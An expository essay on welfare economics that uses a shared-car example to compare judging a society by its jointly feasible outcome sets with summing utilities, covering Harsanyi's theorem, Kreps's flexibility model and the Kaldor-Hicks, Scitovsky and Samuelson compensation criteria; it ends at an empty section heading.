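# Judging a society by what its members can jointly achieve instead of by the sum of their utilities

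## What a jointly achievable outcome is

Welfare economics is the study of whether one state of a society is better than another. Its main tool is the social objective, a rule that ranks or scores situations for a whole group of people. The best-known social objective adds up everyone's utility, a number for how well off each person is. Much of the dispute about it is over whether anyone can measure utility or compare one person's with another's, and whether the utility of the badly off should count for more.

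Other proposals build the objective from the set of outcomes that people could bring about together, not only from the utilities they end up with. Bargaining theorists pick an outcome from such a set. Some welfare economists compare the sets open to a society before and after a policy, and writers on freedom try to measure how large a set is. A small example is enough to define the basic objects that all this work uses.

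### Two people and one car

Ana and Ben live together. On Saturday each of them can stay home, go to town or go to the coast. If each has a car, all nine pairs of choices are possible. Now suppose they share one car, which makes only one trip. They can travel together, or one can travel while the other stays home, but one cannot go to town while the other goes to the coast, so only seven pairs are possible.

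A pair such as "Ana at the coast, Ben in town" is an outcome profile: a list of what happens to each person, with one entry per person. The joint feasible set contains all the outcome profiles that the people concerned could bring about together, so it has nine members with two cars and seven with one. Ana's individual option set contains everything she gets in at least one profile of the joint feasible set. With two cars that means home, town and coast. With one car it still means home, town and coast, because for each place there is some arrangement that gets her there, and the same holds for Ben. The loss of the second car therefore does not appear in the separate lists. A surveyor who asked Ana and Ben one at a time where they could go would write down three places for each of them in both cases. (The same two lists would also fit a couple who must always travel together and who have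 only three profiles.)

Options are independent when every combination of the people's individual options is jointly feasible, which makes the joint set the product of the individual sets. With finitely many options, this can be checked by counting the feasible combinations. Ana and Ben have three options each, which makes nine combinations. All nine are feasible with two cars, so their options are independent, but only seven are feasible with one car. Ana's options then depend on Ben's plan. If he stays home, she can choose any of the three places, but if he drives to town, she can choose only home or town.

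Game theory has long had a model for this. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) lets each player's constraints depend on every player's strategy. *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint* (Braouezec and Kiani, 2022) starts from such individual constraints and collects the strategy profiles in which each player's choice is open to them given what the others choose. One of its examples is a climate treaty that caps total emissions, so each country may emit anything from zero up to the cap minus what the other countries emit. If two countries share a cap of 10, each country's individual option set runs from 0 to 10, but they would break the treaty if both emitted 10.

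We can connect the example with the usual social objective by assigning utilities. Ana gets 0 at home, 2 in town and 3 at the coast, and Ben gets 0 at home, 3 in town and 1 at the coast. Neither cares where the other goes. The table lists Ana's utility first.

| | Ben at home | Ben in town | Ben at the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at home | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Ana in town | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 1), two cars only |
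| Ana at the coast | (3, 0) | (3, 3), two cars only | (3, 1) |

The utility-possibility set is the joint feasible set written as lists of utilities, one number per person:

- With two cars: {(0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 3)}
- With one car: {(0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3), (2, 0), (2, 3), (3, 0), (3, 1)}

With two cars, the highest sum is 6, when Ana goes to the coast and Ben to town. With one car they have to travel together, so the best they can do is go to town, for 2 + 3 = 5, since a joint trip to the coast gives 4. The maximised sum is one way to value a whole joint set, and its fall from 6 to 5 reflects a loss that doesn't appear in the separate lists. But it doesn't change when only profiles with lower sums are lost. If roadworks had ruled out just the profile worth (2, 1), the maximised sum would still be 6.

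Writing profiles as utilities can also lose information. In this example, all nine utility pairs differ. If Ben were indifferent between the coast and home, with a utility of 0 for each, the two-car set would shrink to six utility pairs, although he and Ana could still spend Saturday in nine different ways.

### Who decides

The joint feasible set does not specify who gets to choose among its members. A guaranteed option is a result that a person can secure whatever the others do. If Ana and Ben each have a car, all three places are guaranteed options for both. With one car, their guaranteed options depend on what happens when one names the coast and the other names the town. If the car then stays in the garage, each is guaranteed only home, because either can block the other's trip by naming the other destination. If Ana instead keeps the keys and Ben stays home when they disagree, she has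 three guaranteed options and he has one. The joint feasible set has the same seven members under either rule.

Social choice theorists and logicians describe such rules as game forms. A game form has a set of actions for each person and a function from combinations of actions to outcomes, with no utilities attached. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a work on the logic of power, defines a group as able to enforce a set of outcomes if it has a joint strategy that keeps the result inside that set however everyone else acts. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, calls such a group "alpha-effective". In these terms, a profile is in the joint feasible set if Ana and Ben, acting together, can enforce that exact profile.

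The case where each person has a car corresponds to the simplest game form, in which the outcome is the pair of chosen strategies. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) presents it alongside a sequential version, where the second player chooses a response to each possible move of the first. The order of moves matters even with two cars. If Ana and Ben leave at the same moment, Ben cannot ensure that he ends up where Ana is. If he leaves after her, he can follow her. All nine profiles remain feasible and each person can still guarantee being in any of the three places, but Ben has gained some control over the combination of places.

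According to a condition in *Beyond Ability*, if two groups with no members in common can each guarantee something, then together they can guarantee both things at once. With only one car, Ana can't be at the coast while Ben is in town, so at most one of them can guarantee their own destination. In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, Peleg (1998) looks for game forms that faithfully represent the distribution of power in a society and let its members exercise their rights simultaneously. No such game form exists for the shared car if Ana has a right to the coast and Ben has a right to the town.

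So if everyone can guarantee each of their individual options, the options are independent. The converse is false. If there are two cars and Ana has the keys to both, all nine profiles are feasible, but Ben can guarantee only that he stays home.

### Adding up over people and over parts of a life

A measure is additive if its value for a whole equals the sum of its values for the parts, and superadditive if its value for the whole is at least that sum. We can apply both definitions to people by defining a group's value as the largest total utility that the group can guarantee its members.

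| | Ana alone | Ben alone | Ana and Ben together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One car, which stays in the garage if they disagree | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| One car, Ana keeps the keys | 3 | 0 | 5 |

With a car each the value is additive over the two people. With one car it is superadditive over them, and the whole exceeds the sum of the parts by 5 under the garage rule and by 2 when Ana has the keys. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) uses the word in this sense, for coalitions in a cooperative game. The reasoning there is that a coalition can always split up and let each part collect what it can get without interference from outsiders, so that acting as one body should never yield less. (*Beyond Ability* also uses the name "superadditivity" for its condition on enforcement, which concerns what groups can bring about and involves no numbers.)

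The parts can also be parts of one person's situation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes giving AI systems an objective built from human power. It scores each person's power in bits, and a person who can attain any one of *k* different goals for sure scores log₂ *k*. One of its axioms makes this score additive over parts of a person's situation that do not interact. With her own car, Ana has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she also has a free choice between two films for the evening, and her goals are combinations such as "coast and comedy", she has six attainable goals and log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, with 1.58 from the trip and 1 from the film. The paper notes that, because of another of its axioms, it cannot also require additivity over such parts for the aggregate power of several people.

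Their aggregate depends only on the individual scores. In a footnote, they mention the alternative of scoring every group's collective power by its capability to attain collective goals. Their individual scores contain more information than lists of options because each score accounts for how other people are likely to act. For example, Ana's score is lower if Ben is likely to want their shared car for a different trip. But the objective includes no separate score for what Ana and Ben can do as a pair.

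### Three uses of a joint set

Joint sets can be compared as wholes. We can ask whether Ana and Ben are better placed with two cars or with one before they decide where to go. Here the comparison is easy, because the two-car set contains every one-car profile and two more. But if the loss of the second car coincided with a new bus to the lake, each set would contain profiles missing from the other, and inclusion would no longer rank them. Economists have judged policies by unrealised possibilities since at least 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* reports the objection that the mere possibility of compensation is little comfort to the losers.

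A second use is to choose a point. Ana and Ben have one car and seven profiles, and they want to know which profile to settle on. John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory makes this kind of choice for two parties. It selects one pair from the set of utility pairs they can reach, based on that set and the pair they fall back on if they fail to agree.

Finally, one can measure a set's size. A plain count gives 9 and 7. The literature on freedom began with counts of the options on a single person's menu and later added quality and diversity. In the car example, each person's menu has 3 options with either number of cars, so one has to measure the size of the joint set to detect the difference.

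These uses overlap. Any measure of size can be used to compare sets, although checking whether one set contains another needs no measure. Maximising the sum of utilities both picks a point in the set and gives the set a score, the highest sum it allows.

### Welfarism, and which uses keep it

Welfarism is the view that only utilities count. Ng (1990) writes it as *w* = *w*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *uₙ*), where *w* is the social objective and each *u* is one person's utility. The sum is one form of this function, but the formula also allows others, such as one that counts Ana's utility three times. Under that objective, a joint trip to the coast beats a joint trip to town by 10 to 9. *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism* (Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues, 2008) gives a narrower account, in which welfarist economics ignores who receives the utility. It also separates welfarism from three tenets that usually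 accompany it in economics: people rationally choose what they prefer, they are the best judges of their own utility, and outcomes are what matters.

Brouwer and colleagues quote two definitions whose difference matters when we compare joint sets. In Jeremiah Hurley's, the goodness of a situation depends solely on the utility levels that individuals attain in it. In Amartya Sen's, the judgement uses only utility information. Suppose Ana and Ben both stay home on a wet Saturday. They attain utilities of (0, 0) with either number of cars, so the two situations are equally good by Hurley's definition. Anyone who compares the utility-possibility sets will prefer the situation with two cars. That comparison fits Sen's definition because it uses only utility information, although the utilities are those of trips that nobody took.

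The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits welfarism into two conditions, which show more exactly where the break occurs. Under the Paretian condition, two alternatives are equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Under the independence condition, the ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's utility levels in those two. If Ana and Ben care only about where they end up, preferring the wet Saturday with two cars violates the Paretian condition. It also violates the independence condition if the preference would change with Ben's utility for a trip he does not take.

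Choosing a point is more compatible with welfarism. Nash described the alternatives by their utility levels alone, and a rule that selects the feasible profile with the highest sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities also uses only those levels. A rule under which they take turns deciding uses other information, so it is not welfarist. Other rules fall in between. One divides each person's utility by the most they could have had. It uses only utilities, but it can violate the independence condition because the most Ana could have had lies in some other profile.

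Counting jointly achievable outcomes departs from welfarism entirely, because the count drops from 9 to 7 whether Ben loves the coast or hates it. Scoring the same sets by their best sum of utilities, 6 and 5, still fits Sen's wording of welfarism. Sen's own alternative replaces utility with a capability set, the combinations of doings and beings open to one person. This is still an individual option set, but with richer contents. Brouwer and colleagues suggest that capabilities could replace utilities in a framework that is no longer welfarist.

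A welfarist can reply by including the value of having options in the utilities themselves. Brouwer and colleagues accept that people can draw utility from processes and freedoms as well as from goods. If Ana enjoys having a car of her own, and this is worth 1 to her wherever she spends the day, the utilities on the wet Saturday are (1, 0) with two cars and (0, 0) with one, so the ordinary sum ranks two cars higher without using joint sets. But this works only to the extent that Ana cares about having the car. If she is indifferent to it on days when she stays home, the second car adds nothing to the sum on those days, however many profiles it makes feasible. Brouwer and colleagues also object to reducing every social choice to preferences by letting people have preferences about preferences, which they think makes the concept of utility circular.

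## The case for summing utilities

The usual social objective is the sum of people's utilities, but its founders gave little reason for adding them. Jeremy Bentham said to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. As Greaves remarks in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he never tried to justify the summing. He could have multiplied utilities, as Nash's bargaining theory does with each party's gain, or given extra weight to the badly off. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955.

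### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, conceded that the naive idea of social welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities had not withstood criticism. He started instead from choice under risk. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. Those preferences fix the utilities, called von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utilities, once a zero and a unit are chosen. One axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. This axiom is unrelated to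 the independence of options. If Ana's VNM utilities are 0 at home, 2 in town and 3 at the coast, she is indifferent between a sure day in town and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of the coast and a 1/3 chance of home.

The theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms, and so does the social ranking of lotteries. The third premise is a Pareto condition: if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is socially at least as good, and if it is also better for someone, it is socially better. It follows that the social ranking has a VNM utility function *W* of the form

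*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *aₙuₙ* + *b*,

where the *u*s are the individuals' VNM utilities, the weights *a* are positive and *b* is a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a two-person proof that carries over to Ana and Ben. Write *W*(town, coast) for the social utility of Ana being in town and Ben at the coast, and set *W*(home, home) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads sends Ana to town and Ben to the coast, and tails keeps both at home. In the second, heads sends Ana to town alone, and tails sends Ben to the coast alone. Ana has an even chance of town in both and Ben has an even chance of the coast in both, so each is indifferent, and the Pareto condition makes the two tosses equally good. Their expected social utilities must then be equal:

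½*W*(town, coast) = ½*W*(town, home) + ½*W*(home, coast).

Doubling both sides splits the value of the profile into one part for Ana's trip and one for Ben's.

If Ben stays home, he is unaffected by whether Ana gets town or a two-in-three chance of the coast. Ana is indifferent between the two, so *W*(town, home) must be two thirds of *W*(coast, home). Ana's part of *W* is therefore proportional to her VNM utility. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so *W* is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

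This proof uses profiles in which either person travels without the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar unstated assumption, that different people's outcomes can be freely recombined. They find it harmless because ethics can consider merely possible situations. The theorem also holds without the assumption, but the proof is less intuitive and the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ana and Ben had identical tastes and always had to travel together, the social ranking would determine only the sum of their weights.

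In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) prove a version of the theorem that doesn't require the set of possible allocations to be a product of individual sets, so a shared car is not a counterexample. They point out that a product fits badly when people share public goods or exchange services, and sometimes even with private goods, once the analysis accounts for limited resources.

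The premises are more open to dispute. In the first coin toss, Ana and Ben either both travel or both stay at home, while in the second, only one of them travels. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first toss even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent, and Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. In 1967, Peter Diamond questioned applying the expected-utility axioms to society. Suppose one seat on a trip must go to Ana or Ben, and either choice would be equally good. The axioms imply that tossing a coin for the seat is exactly as good as giving it to Ana. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

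### Is it a sum of well-being?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. VNM utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up how well off people are, and the theorem doesn't connect the two scales. Suppose Ana's and Ben's well-being is the square of their VNM utility, and the theorem's weights are both 1. The profile in which Ana goes to the coast and Ben stays home has VNM utilities of (3, 0), and the one with Ana in town and Ben at the coast has (2, 1). Both add up to 3, so Harsanyi's sum ranks them equally. In well-being, the profiles are (9, 0) and (4, 1), which add up to 9 and 5, so a utilitarian would prefer the first.

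John Weymark developed a related point in 1991. Squaring each person's utility numbers leaves the order of sure outcomes unchanged, so the squares represent the same preferences. If *v* is the squared utility, the social objective becomes √*v*₁ + √*v*₂, which is no longer a sum of the individual numbers. On this view, the objective is linear because of a convenient choice of scale.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by introducing an observer who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being before considering any lotteries. They assume only that the well-being numbers she assigns to each person order sure outcomes as that person does. They then suppose that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, her ranking of outcomes must also be a ranking by a weighted sum of VNM utilities. If outcomes vary continuously and people's fortunes can vary separately,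 the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's well-being is itself a VNM utility, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Squared VNM utilities don't meet this condition. On a graph with Ana's and Ben's VNM utilities on the axes, profiles with equal total well-being would lie on arcs of circles, while profiles with an equal weighted sum lie on straight lines.

The squares also cause a problem in a single choice. An observer who maximised expected total well-being would prefer giving Ana a two-in-three chance of the coast, worth 6 on average, to giving her a sure day in town, worth 4. But Ana is indifferent and Ben is unaffected, so this preference violates the Pareto condition. A utilitarian who wants to keep Sen's separate scale therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. That position is possible, given the doubts about equality and fairness, but it gives up more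 than calling the theorem irrelevant would.

Greaves replies instead that before decision theory, "well-being" had no settled meaning on questions of how much. Similarly, whether one cubic package is twice as big as another depends on whether "big" refers to side length, face area or volume. On her account, Harsanyi chose one precise meaning for a vague word and showed that, under that meaning, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true. The weakness of this reply is that other precise meanings are available, and they need not agree with the VNM scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, including one from health economics based on how many years in one state are as good as one year in another. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored,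 but he still finds their defence of Harsanyi inadequate on normative grounds.

Even without agreement on the scale, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If the squares measure well-being, Ana is risk-averse about well-being, since she accepts a sure 4 over a gamble that averages 6. Harsanyi's sum then implies the same degree of aversion to inequality in well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify it with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. It becomes the utilitarian sum if people should be neutral about risk in well-being, so that a sure amount is as good as an even chance of double or nothing. They report Broome's view that such neutrality is implausible at first sight.

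None of these arguments establishes that the weights must be equal. The objective that counts Ana's utility three times satisfies every premise of the theorem. To exclude it, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

### The value of a joint feasible set

Harsanyi's theorem ranks outcomes and lotteries. For a joint feasible set *S*, a sum theorist can use the maximised sum from the car example:

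*V*(*S*) = the largest value of *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ* over all profiles in *S*.

This assumes that people will choose the best profile, but Ana and Ben don't if they argue about the destination and stay at home.

When options are independent and each person cares only about their own entry in the profile, *V* is additive over people. Ana and Ben can each get at most their own best utility, so no profile's total can exceed the sum of those two. Because their options are independent, they can both have their favourites at once, so the largest total equals that sum. Hence *V*(*S*) = *V*(*S*₁) + *V*(*S*₂), where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the individual option sets. With two cars, this gives 6 = 3 + 3. The same proof works for any number of people.

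If options are not independent, the upper limit still holds, but the members may not be able to reach it. With one car, *V* is 5 while the individual option sets are still worth 3 each, so the couple lose 1 because they cannot both have their favourites. The loss can be zero even when options are not independent. If Ben's utility at the coast were also 3, they could drive there together for a total of 6, the same *V* as with two cars.

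Superadditivity compares what people can achieve together with what each could achieve before they joined forces. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the sets of options Ana and Ben have separately, let *T* be their joint feasible set once they join, and let *V* be the highest total utility available in a set. If joining keeps all their separate options, *T* contains every combination of an option from *R*₁ with one from *R*₂. The best of these combinations has a total of *V*(*R*₁) + *V*(*R*₂), so *V*(*T*) ≥ *V*(*R*₁) + *V*(*R*₂). The inequality is strict only if joining makes possible a new profile with a higher total.

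Suppose Ana and Ben live apart without cars, and each can stay home or take the bus to town. Their best options are worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben, so *V* is 5. If they join and can afford to hire a car for a trip to the coast, they gain a profile worth 3 + 1 = 4, and *V* stays at 5. If the car can also take them to a lake, worth 4 to Ana and 3 to Ben, *V* rises to 7. Without the condition that they keep their separate options, *V* could fall. For example, if each owned a car and they sold one when they moved in together, *V* would fall from 6 to 5.

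### Options that nobody would choose

*V* depends on a set only through its best profile, which is why the roadworks in the earlier example left *V* at 6. *V* would still be 6 if someone with authority over Ana and Ben ordered her to the coast and him to town, although the number of their joint options would fall from nine to one. This dependence on the best profile alone is the main difference between the sum and views that value the set itself. It also means that merging two sets never produces a set better than both, since the best profile in the merged set already belonged to one of them.

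People who judge a society by the sum of utilities can accept that options matter as means. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, compare the welfarist with parents who give their children opportunities even though the parents ultimately care about something else. But *V* can reflect even this instrumental value only if it allows for people not yet knowing what they will want.

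Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and he allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either alone. The natural motive is uncertainty about one's own future tastes, as Sadowski (2009) explains in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*. Someone who may want fish or meat tomorrow has a reason to prefer a menu with both, although they will eat only one. In Sadowski's notation, Kreps's value of a menu *A* is

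*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *π*(*s*) · max *uₛ*(*x*) over all *x* in *A*,

where each *s* is a possible taste, *π*(*s*) is its weight, and *uₛ*(*x*) is the utility of item *x* under that taste. Nehring (1999) later derived this kind of valuation from an axiom that expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation".

Kreps wrote about individual choice. The formula also applies to a group if we treat the joint feasible set as the menu and maximise total utility once everyone's tastes are known. Suppose Ana and Ben will each turn out to want either town or the coast, independently and with even odds. Each gets a utility of 1 from reaching the place they want and 0 otherwise. The table gives the best total in each case and the total under a fixed plan that sends Ana to the coast and Ben to town.

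| What they turn out to want | Two cars | One shared car | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want town | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both want the coast | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana the coast, Ben town | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana town, Ben the coast | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected total | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

When tastes were known, the fixed plan was as good as two cars. Now that tastes are uncertain, it is worth half as much, because any of the three profiles it rules out might turn out to be the best one. The second car is worth 0.5 here, but its value depends on how often the couple disagree. If they want the same place with probability *p*, one car gives an expected total of 1 + *p*, so the second car adds 1 − *p*, which is nothing if they always agree. With two cars the expected total is 2 whatever *p* is, because additivity over people requires independent options but not independent tastes.

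This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Five of the nine two-car profiles leave somebody at home, and since neither person ever wants to stay home, *V* would be the same without those profiles. A sum theorist can add a small chance that Ana wakes up with a cold and prefers to stay in, which would give some of them a value. But the sum theorist still gives no value to an option that no possible taste would favour, and someone who values choice for its own sake would disagree.

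Kreps's formula has two further limits. First, it cannot separate the strength of a taste from its probability, as Sadowski notes of existing models of this kind. A half chance of wanting something worth 1 contributes as much as a quarter chance of wanting something worth 2, so we cannot tell them apart by observing which menus people choose. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained uniqueness results that Kreps's model lacked by enriching the set of things the person chooses between. Second, Kreps's formula never assigns a menu a lower value than a smaller menu it contains, but people sometimes prefer fewer options. If Ana has an exam on Monday, she may be glad to have no car on Saturday. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini let the person prefer such commitment in some contingencies.

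### Comparable utilities and adapted tastes

Summing utilities requires a common unit but, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson explain, not comparable levels. Adding 10 to all of Ana's utilities raises every total by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Tripling only her utilities can reverse the ranking, as it did for the joint trips to town and the coast. We therefore need to know whether Ana's gain from one trip is larger than Ben's loss, and many economists deny that this question has a scientific answer.

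Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing utility between people using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If every such increment counts equally, it can serve as the common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a more sensitive person then gains more well-being from the same rise in income. Harsanyi thought that anyone who satisfies reasonable conditions of rationality and impartiality must act as if they made quantitative comparisons, even if they lack the information to make them objectively. This explains why a rational observer will have some weights for people's utilities, but two observers can satisfy all the premises of his theorem and still disagree about whether one person's utility counts once or three times.

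One can also choose the unit by convention. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives a rule that rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. Ana's town trip then counts for 2/3 and Ben's coast trip for 1/3, and the joint trip to town still has the higher sum, 5/3 to 4/3. But the rule treats the gap between worst and best outcomes as equal for everyone. If Ana mildly prefers the coast to home while Ben needs to reach a hospital in town, their best outcomes still count equally.

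Even perfectly comparable utilities would mislead if people's tastes had adjusted to what they could get. *Multi-Profile Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2004) discusses Sen's complaint that people in bad circumstances cope by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Suppose Ana keeps the keys to the only car, and after some years Ben comes to like staying home as much as going to town, at 3 each. Ana can now go to the coast while Ben stays home, for a total of 6. *V* has risen from 5 to 6 although the couple have no new options, and a second car would now add nothing. Allowing for uncertainty about tastes does not help if Ben's resignation has already narrowed what he might come to want.

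Blackorby and his co-authors reply that welfarism should add up well-being, not expressed desires. On the accounts they favour, a person's assessment of their own well-being is reliable only if they are informed and autonomous, so a welfarist could discount Ben's contentment. But someone then has to decide whether Ben's liking for home is autonomous, and it is hard to see how they could without asking what else he was able to do when he acquired it.

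## Comparing sets of attainable utilities without adding them

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that science offers no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suzumura (2016), in *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen’s Non-Consequentialist Economics*, finds that Robbins denied only that such comparisons have an objective validity that other observers must accept, not that people make them for themselves.

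An economist who agrees with Robbins can still recommend a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off, but few policies qualify. HET Website's *The Paretian System* describes how Roy Harrod illustrated this in 1938 with the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on grain imports. Their repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. Harrod wrote that if nobody can compare the two effects, the economist as an adviser is "completely stultified".

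Kaldor proposed his compensation test in 1939 in reply to Harrod. He argued that economists could make the case for repealing the Corn Laws by showing that the gainers could more than compensate the landowners, and that whether anyone should actually pay was a political question. Hicks adopted this approach in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He rejected sums of utilities because they need weights, and he saw no reason to prefer one system of weights to another, including equal weights.

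### The tests of Kaldor and Hicks

A policy leads to one profile of utilities, but people could reach others under the same policy by redistributing goods or money. The utility-possibility set contains all these profiles, including the actual one. Some versions of the tests only allow redistribution of goods already produced, while others also let production adjust. The utilities only show how each person ranks the outcomes. A 6 is better for Ana than a 3, but the numbers don't measure how much better, and her 6 can't be compared with Ben's.

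Here, one profile beats another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A change passes Kaldor's test if some profile in the new situation's set beats the actual profile in the old situation. Suzumura attributes a separate test to Hicks's work of 1940. A change passes that test if no profile in the old situation's set beats the actual profile in the new situation. HET Website explains this as the losers being unable to bribe the gainers to give up the change.

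### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. The table gives an example, with Ana's utility first.

| | Actual profile | Profile available through redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | (6, 2) | (3, 6) |
| Situation B | (2, 5) | (7, 3) |

A move from A, at (6, 2), to B, at (2, 5), makes Ben better off and Ana worse off. It passes Kaldor's test because B can also reach (7, 3), which gives both of them more than (6, 2), so Ben could more than compensate Ana and still be better off than he was in A. The move back also passes, because A can reach (3, 6), which gives both of them more than (2, 5). The test therefore ranks each situation above the other, which Scitovsky called an "absurd result", according to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

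Utilities like these can arise when the two situations offer different mixes of goods. Suppose B has more wine than A but less bread, and that Ana cares mostly about wine and Ben about bread. When the distribution favours Ana, the extra wine makes B better, and (7, 3) beats (6, 2). When it favours Ben, the extra bread makes A better, and (3, 6) beats (2, 5). The reversal occurs because the actual distribution favours Ana in A and Ben in B. Scitovsky's example also had two people and two goods, with the total of one good rising while the other fell. With a single good that both people want, there would be no reversal, because no way of dividing a smaller total could beat the distribution of a larger one.

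Scitovsky's remedy was to count a change as an improvement only if it passes both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. The move from A to B fails Hicks's test because A's (3, 6) beats (2, 5), and the move back fails it because B's (7, 3) beats (6, 2). The double test therefore leaves A and B unranked. But its result depends on which profiles are actual, even when the two sets stay the same. A move from A's (6, 2) to B would pass both tests if B's actual profile were (7, 3), and a move from B's (2, 5) to A would pass both if A's actual profile were (3, 6).

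### Gorman's result

Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that the double test is not transitive. X can be better than Y, and Y better than Z, although X is not better than Z. The comparisons can even form a cycle. If we add a situation C that allows only the profile (3, 5) and a situation D that allows only (7, 2), we can form such a cycle from four changes.

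| Change | Actual profiles | Profile that beats the old one |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | (6, 2) to (7, 2) | (7, 2) |
| D to B | (7, 2) to (2, 5) | (7, 3) |
| B to C | (2, 5) to (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| C to A | (3, 5) to (6, 2) | (3, 6) |

Every change passes Kaldor's test because of the profile in the last column. It also passes Hicks's test, because no profile attainable in the situation Ana and Ben leave beats the one they arrive at. A government that carried out every change passing both tests could therefore make four changes that each count as improvements and end up where it started.

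### Samuelson's comparison of whole sets

Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, proposed a stricter criterion, under which the comparison should depend on "the totality of all possible positions in each situation" (quoted in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law). One situation is better than another only if its whole utility frontier, the outer edge of its utility-possibility set, lies outside the other's. In an example with a few profiles, the better set must contain, for every profile in the worse set, one that beats it.

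By this criterion A and B are unranked, because nothing in B beats (3, 6) and nothing in A beats (7, 3). Changing the actual distribution cannot bring the contradiction back, because the criterion doesn't refer to the actual profiles. It is also transitive, because if every profile in Z is beaten by something in Y, and every profile in Y is beaten by something in X, then every profile in Z is beaten by something in X. Only two of the four rankings in the circle still hold, A over C and B over D.

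Samuelson's criterion ranks two cars above one, because with two cars Ana and Ben can reach (3, 3), which beats all seven one-car profiles. The maximised sum gives the same ranking. It always agrees when Samuelson's criterion gives a ranking, whatever positive weights we attach to people's utilities. The two approaches differ when Samuelson's criterion gives no ranking. The highest sum is 9 in A and 10 in B, which favours B, but if we double Ben's utilities the highest sums become 15 and 13, which favours A. Samuelson's criterion leaves A and B unranked on either scale, so the only rankings it leaves out are those that depend on how we compare Ana with Ben or on which profile they choose.

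HET Website points out that Samuelson's criterion leaves many ordinary changes unranked, and that applying it requires knowing how people would fare under every hypothetical redistribution. Suzumura adds that its rankings can contradict the Pareto principle. For example, if Ana and Ben both prefer driving to town over staying home, but would drive to town with one car and stay home with two, they are both better off with one car, but Samuelson's criterion ranks two cars higher.

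### Compensation that nobody pays

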